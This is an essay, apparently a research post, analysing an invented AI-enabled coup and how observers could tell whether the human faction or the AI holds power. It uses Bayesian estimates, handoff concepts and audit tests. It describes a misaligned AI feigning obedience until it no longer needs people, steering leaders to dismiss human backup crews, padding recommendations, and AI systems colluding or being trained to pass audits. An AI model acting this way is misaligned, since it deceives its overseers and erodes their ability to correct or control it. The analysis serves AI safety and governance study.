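Breakdowns helped some of the companies Vernon wrote about. Governments that had seized oil facilities sometimes found that they couldn't run them well and had to invite the foreign companies back. According to a book review published by CAIA, a professional body for investment analysts, the companies could then demand very good terms until they had repaired everything, after which their position weakened again. If a serious failure stopped the AI's robots, the regime might likewise need its human engineers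 back. The engineers would have to be alive, in the country and still able to do the work, and they would be wise to settle their terms before finishing the repairs.

A faction can prepare for this by keeping full human crews at the power stations, pay offices and data centres, and having them run everything without the AI for a few days each month. This wastes money and slows the government. Suppose it lowers the joint value from 100 to 95, but the fallbacks after six years are 25 and 25 rather than 5 and 85. The faction's share is then (95 + 25 − 25)/2, or 47.5, compared with 10 if it had let the crews go.

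This policy would leave the AI with a share of 47.5 instead of 90. To argue against it, the AI could truthfully tell the leaders that the crews were slower, more expensive and more likely to make mistakes than its robots. The two leaders in the invented case think the AI is loyal, so they would probably take its advice and dismiss the crews.

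## How an outside observer could tell which partner is in charge

Six months after the seizure in the invented case, a foreign analyst sees a head of government giving orders and an AI carrying them out. The analyst would see the same thing whether the leaders were in charge or the AI could remove them at any time but kept them because they were still useful.

### An AI that hands power back

In a 2025 debate under a post announcing Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups, Lukas Finnveden, a co-author of the report, thought a successful coup would be evidence that the AI was aligned. It would show that AI could take over a country, that somebody had told it to, and that it then "handed the power right back to that person". Most people oppose a coup, so the plotters can't easily employ people to control the AI, and they have to trust it when it could most easily keep the power for itself.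 Finnveden reasoned that if it gives the power back anyway, alignment was probably already going well.

Another commenter doubted that this was strong evidence. If a misaligned AI had used humans to take over the United States because it was convenient, those humans would still be useful after the coup, and the AI might keep them on while it gathered more power. The commenter gave more weight to the fact that a coup had happened at all. Hardly anyone wants a small group to seize power, and some of the precautions against it, such as good security and audits of AI systems, also protect against misaligned AI, so a country that had let a coup happen had probably neglected alignment too.

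Finnveden largely accepted the point about usefulness. He asked how to classify a case in which the AI is almost certain to prevail eventually, but temporarily keeps a leader who believes he is in charge because this is convenient for international politics. He conceded that his argument fails if that counts as a human takeover. This case is very close to a joint seizure, and an observer can't tell who will prevail from how it is classified.

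### How much obedience proves

An analyst can use Bayes' rule to work out how much the disagreement matters. The analyst multiplies the starting odds by how many times likelier the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other.

Suppose the analyst initially thinks the AI is as likely to be loyal as misaligned. A loyal AI always hands power back. A misaligned AI always does so if it still needs people, and does so 10% of the time if it doesn't. (The 10% allows for odd cases. *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* mentions an AI that knows it is misaligned but is honest enough to return power for that very reason.)

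In this example, an observer thinks the AI is equally likely to be loyal or misaligned, then sees it obey an order. A loyal AI always obeys, while a misaligned one always obeys if it still needs people but only 10% of the time if it doesn't. If the AI needs nobody, its obedience raises the chance that it is loyal from 50% to 91%. If there is a 50% chance that it still needs people, a misaligned AI would obey 55% of the time, so obedience raises the chance of loyalty only to 65%.

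| Chance that the AI still needs people | Chance that a misaligned AI obeys | Chance that an obedient AI is loyal, starting from 50% | The same, starting from 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 91% | 77% |
| 50% | 55% | 65% | 38% |
| 90% | 91% | 52% | 27% |
| 100% | 100% | 50% | 25% |

The last column is for analysts who agree that a country vulnerable to a coup has probably neglected alignment. In the bottom row, obedience is worth nothing. The lower rows are the realistic ones for now, because people still do almost all physical work in late 2026.

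An AI may also obey because a takeover might fail. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* argues that the classic case for expecting AI to seize power relies heavily on takeover being very easy, and that the AI's choice is much more complicated if it isn't. A misaligned AI that needs no human help but has only a 60% chance of winning might well wait. Its obedience while it waited would be weaker evidence of loyalty than the table suggests.

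A long record of obedience is weaker evidence of an AI's loyalty than it seems. If a misaligned AI had a 91% chance of obeying on each of ten occasions, independently, it would obey all ten times only 39% of the time, and ten obedient acts would raise the chance that the AI is loyal from 50% to 72%. But a misaligned AI would probably obey each time for the same reason, which is that it still needs people. If that need either exists throughout or doesn't exist at all, the chance of loyalty rises only to about 53%.

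Loyalty is also separate from control. If the analyst already has good evidence that the AI is misaligned, its obedience suggests that it isn't yet confident it would win if it openly turned against the faction, which is good news for the faction. Obedience becomes a much better test of loyalty once the AI can manage without people, but by then the faction can do little if the AI proves disloyal.

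### Handing over decisions and handing over trust

In *Types of Handoff to AIs* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the AI 2027 scenario, distinguishes two kinds of handoff that the word "control" tends to blur. People hand over *trust* when an AI could ruin them if it chose to and they rely on it not to. They hand over *decisions* when the AI in practice makes the choices, even if a person still approves each one.

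His example of the second is a child king who trusts his Grand Vizier to manage the kingdom. The king's word is still law, but an outsider who wants to know whether the kingdom will invade its neighbour or reform its taxes should study the vizier's mind and mostly ignore the king's.

In a joint regime, the faction has handed over trust once it would lose an open conflict with the AI. It has handed over decisions once an observer could predict the government's actions better from the AI's aims than from the leaders' aims. These can happen at very different times. In the AI 2027 ending where AI takes over the world, Kokotajlo puts the point of no return at about September 2027, but human leaders keep arguing and issuing orders, which the AI obeys, for at least several more months. In the other ending, the AI negotiates a treaty with its Chinese counterpart in 2028. The human committee overseeing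 it doesn't object, because whenever it objected in the past, the AI patiently persuaded it to change its mind.

The two endings illustrate how easily a real observer could mistake visible decision-making for control. Kokotajlo expects powerful people to trust AI too early and to wait too long before letting it make decisions. If he is right, there may be a period when leaders are still visibly making decisions but could no longer win a fight with the AI.

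He finds it hard to imagine an AI that makes all the important decisions but couldn't take over. Such an AI seems easier to imagine in a joint seizure of power. On the first morning in the invented case, the AI issues most of the government's orders, but soldiers could still shut off its electricity.

One commenter on Kokotajlo's post pointed out that a president might make every decision personally but base all of them on an AI's briefings, which starts to look like a disguised handover of decisions. Another, Onni, called both handing over decisions and handing over trust slippery concepts. A company's employees could destroy it if they all acted together, yet nobody says the shareholders have handed over trust to them. Onni would rather ask how much oversight there is, how good the checks and balances are, and whether power has gone to one AI or to several competing ones.

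This seems right as advice about what to look for. The distinction is still useful because oversight can be thorough but powerless, as when a committee reads every order but can't stop any of them.

### Losing control without a clear moment

Onni also doubted that anyone would ever make a decision that felt like handing over trust. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Benjamin Boudreaux, a policy researcher there, similarly warns that people might lose their agency, the ability to set and pursue their own aims, without any dramatic moment. Each decision to delegate could be sensible, and the result might feel like a relief.

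In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) model this erosion using social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups decide. A decisive coalition is a group whose members can settle a question if they agree. It is minimal if losing any member would stop it from being decisive. Moon and Boudreaux propose to track how decisive coalitions are distributed, how small the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

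In a council of five ministers that decides by majority, any three can settle a question, so there are ten minimal coalitions, all human. If the regime replaces two ministers with AI agents, only one of the ten is still entirely human. If it replaces a third, none is, and the three agents can outvote the two remaining people. If those agents always vote together, they decide everything. Moon and Boudreaux identify this as the end state of the process, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices.

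In the model, control can shift to AI in three ways: people lose their places in decisions, AI gains places, or AI shapes the options people choose from, which is called agenda control. In the earlier strike example, the leaders chose freely among three options that the AI had drafted. An observer who counted votes would have seen only humans voting and missed the AI's influence.

An outside observer can learn more about which partner is in charge from the ruling coalition's membership than from its size, provided somebody checks who drafts the options it considers. Size reveals little because an ordinary dictatorship also has one small group that decides everything. In the invented case, the coup took the country most of the way to that kind of rule in a night.

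Boudreaux suggests watching for changes in how often people override the AI, how much time they have to decide, and how wide its authority is. Moon and Boudreaux also advise organizations to test whether they could restore human decision-making. Unlike a count of votes, such a test would show whether the faction could still govern after an open break with the AI.

### Signs that an observer could check

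An outsider will rarely see a regime's internal records, but can look for signs that it depends on people. Such a regime has to recruit and train them, and satellite photographs show staff car parks at power stations. Defectors and foreign suppliers may know more.

If the human leaders reverse a decision against the AI's advice, that is evidence that they are in charge, because it shows that they held a different view and that somebody carried it out. The evidence is weak if the subject was trivial or if the AI had asked for more than it wanted. An AI that hopes to automate three power stations could recommend five and let the leaders bargain it down to three.

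An observer can also misread the number of reversals. Suppose the leaders rejected 50 of 1,000 recommendations in the first year and ten of 1,000 in the third. They may have become passive, or the AI may have improved. Leaked records could show that both happened. If 80 recommendations were harmful in the first year and the leaders stopped 40 of them, they caught half. If 40 were harmful in the third year and they stopped four, they caught only a tenth. The AI would have improved, but the leaders would have become much worse at catching its harmful recommendations.

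An observer learns the most from cases where the leaders overrule the AI and deny it something it would want in an open conflict with them. For example, if the AI advised the leaders to dismiss the human crews at the power stations, and the crews are still working there a year later, the leaders can probably still make decisions that matter. But an AI that could defeat the leaders might also have let the matter go.

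The best evidence of what the faction could do alone is how its systems run without the AI, if the period is long enough. Two full pay cycles by hand would test whether the faction can run payroll, but switching the payroll agents off for three days between paydays would not.

When the human faction tests whether it can run a system without the AI, an analyst should ask who chose the date and who wrote the instructions. If clerks follow a manual that the AI updated the night before, the test shows only that they can work with the AI's help. A test of one system is also weak evidence about the others. If the faction needs five systems and each has an independent 90% chance of working without the AI, the chance that all five will work is only 59%.

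To judge whether the AI could manage without the faction, an analyst needs evidence such as a power station that kept running through a winter, breakdowns included, with no crew on site. A successful test doesn't measure this. An empty car park would suggest that the station runs without people, but the crew might have moved to a control room elsewhere.

An outside observer could look at audits by people the AI did not choose. Forethought recommends alignment audits, which look for hidden aims, and stress tests of whole systems. A clean result is stronger evidence of loyalty when the auditors are more likely to catch a hidden aim. If they would find one 30% of the time and never raise a false alarm, a clean audit raises the chance that the AI is loyal from 50% to only 59%. If they would find one 90% of the time, the chance rises to 91%.

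The auditors also need their own tools and direct access to the model and its training data. Even then, as one participant in the 2025 discussion pointed out, somebody planning to seize power might train AI to pass such audits.

An audit that finds a serious fault in the AI can lead to better evidence of human control than a clean audit does. If the regime responds by withdrawing the model for a month and everything keeps running, that shows people can still act on what they learn. A clean audit may be good evidence about the AI's aims without showing which partner would win a conflict.

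Offline master keys are a good sign of the human faction's control only if somebody has tested them. The best evidence would be that officials recently used them to block an agent and it stayed blocked. The analyst also needs to know which systems accept the keys, because a key to the ministries' network gives the faction no power over a copy of the AI running on somebody else's computers abroad.

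### Common errors

The most common error is probably to mistake possession for control. An analyst may credit the human faction with computers that its soldiers guard but can't operate, or credit the AI with a payroll that would stop without the human crews who keep the power on. An analyst can avoid both mistakes by asking the four questions about use, denial, replacement and endurance.

Another error is to assume, without evidence, that the AI's many copies act as one or that different AI systems are rivals. Kokotajlo describes two extremes. People might depend on a single agent that runs their security, or on models from several companies that watch one another, in which case people lose only if all the models collude. Suppose three systems each have a 20% chance of turning against the faction. If their choices are independent, the chance that all three turn is 0.8%. If they always choose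 alike, it is 20%, or 25 times as high.

Visible competition between the systems doesn't settle which figure is closer. A comment under *Linkpost Robin Hanson why not wait on AI risk* suggests that AI systems might compete fiercely, or even fight, and still exclude humans from any deal they reach, as European powers often did with their native allies. Copies of one model can also disagree, as some did in OpenAI's July incident when they refused to take part. Better evidence would be one system exposing another's serious misconduct even though doing so somewhat harms its own interests, or copies acting together even when their instructions conflict.

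Calm also does not necessarily mean consent. People may be quiet because they accept the regime, fear it, or find life under it convenient. Calm between the partners is no easier to interpret. The leaders may have stopped objecting because the AI serves them well, or because they always lose the argument. The AI may be loyal, too weak to act, or waiting until it has more robots. Emerson's account of power implies that an analyst would learn more from even a minor dispute.

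A judgement from a single date can be badly wrong about where a regime is going. Suppose two regimes each have human crews at 40 of their 100 power stations. A year ago the first had crews at 60 and the second at 30. If both trends continue, in two years the first will have crews at none of its stations and the second at 60. Temporary events can also mislead an observer. In the week after a major failure of the AI's systems, people may be running nearly everything by hand, and an observer who visited then would greatly overestimate how much the human faction could do alone a month later.
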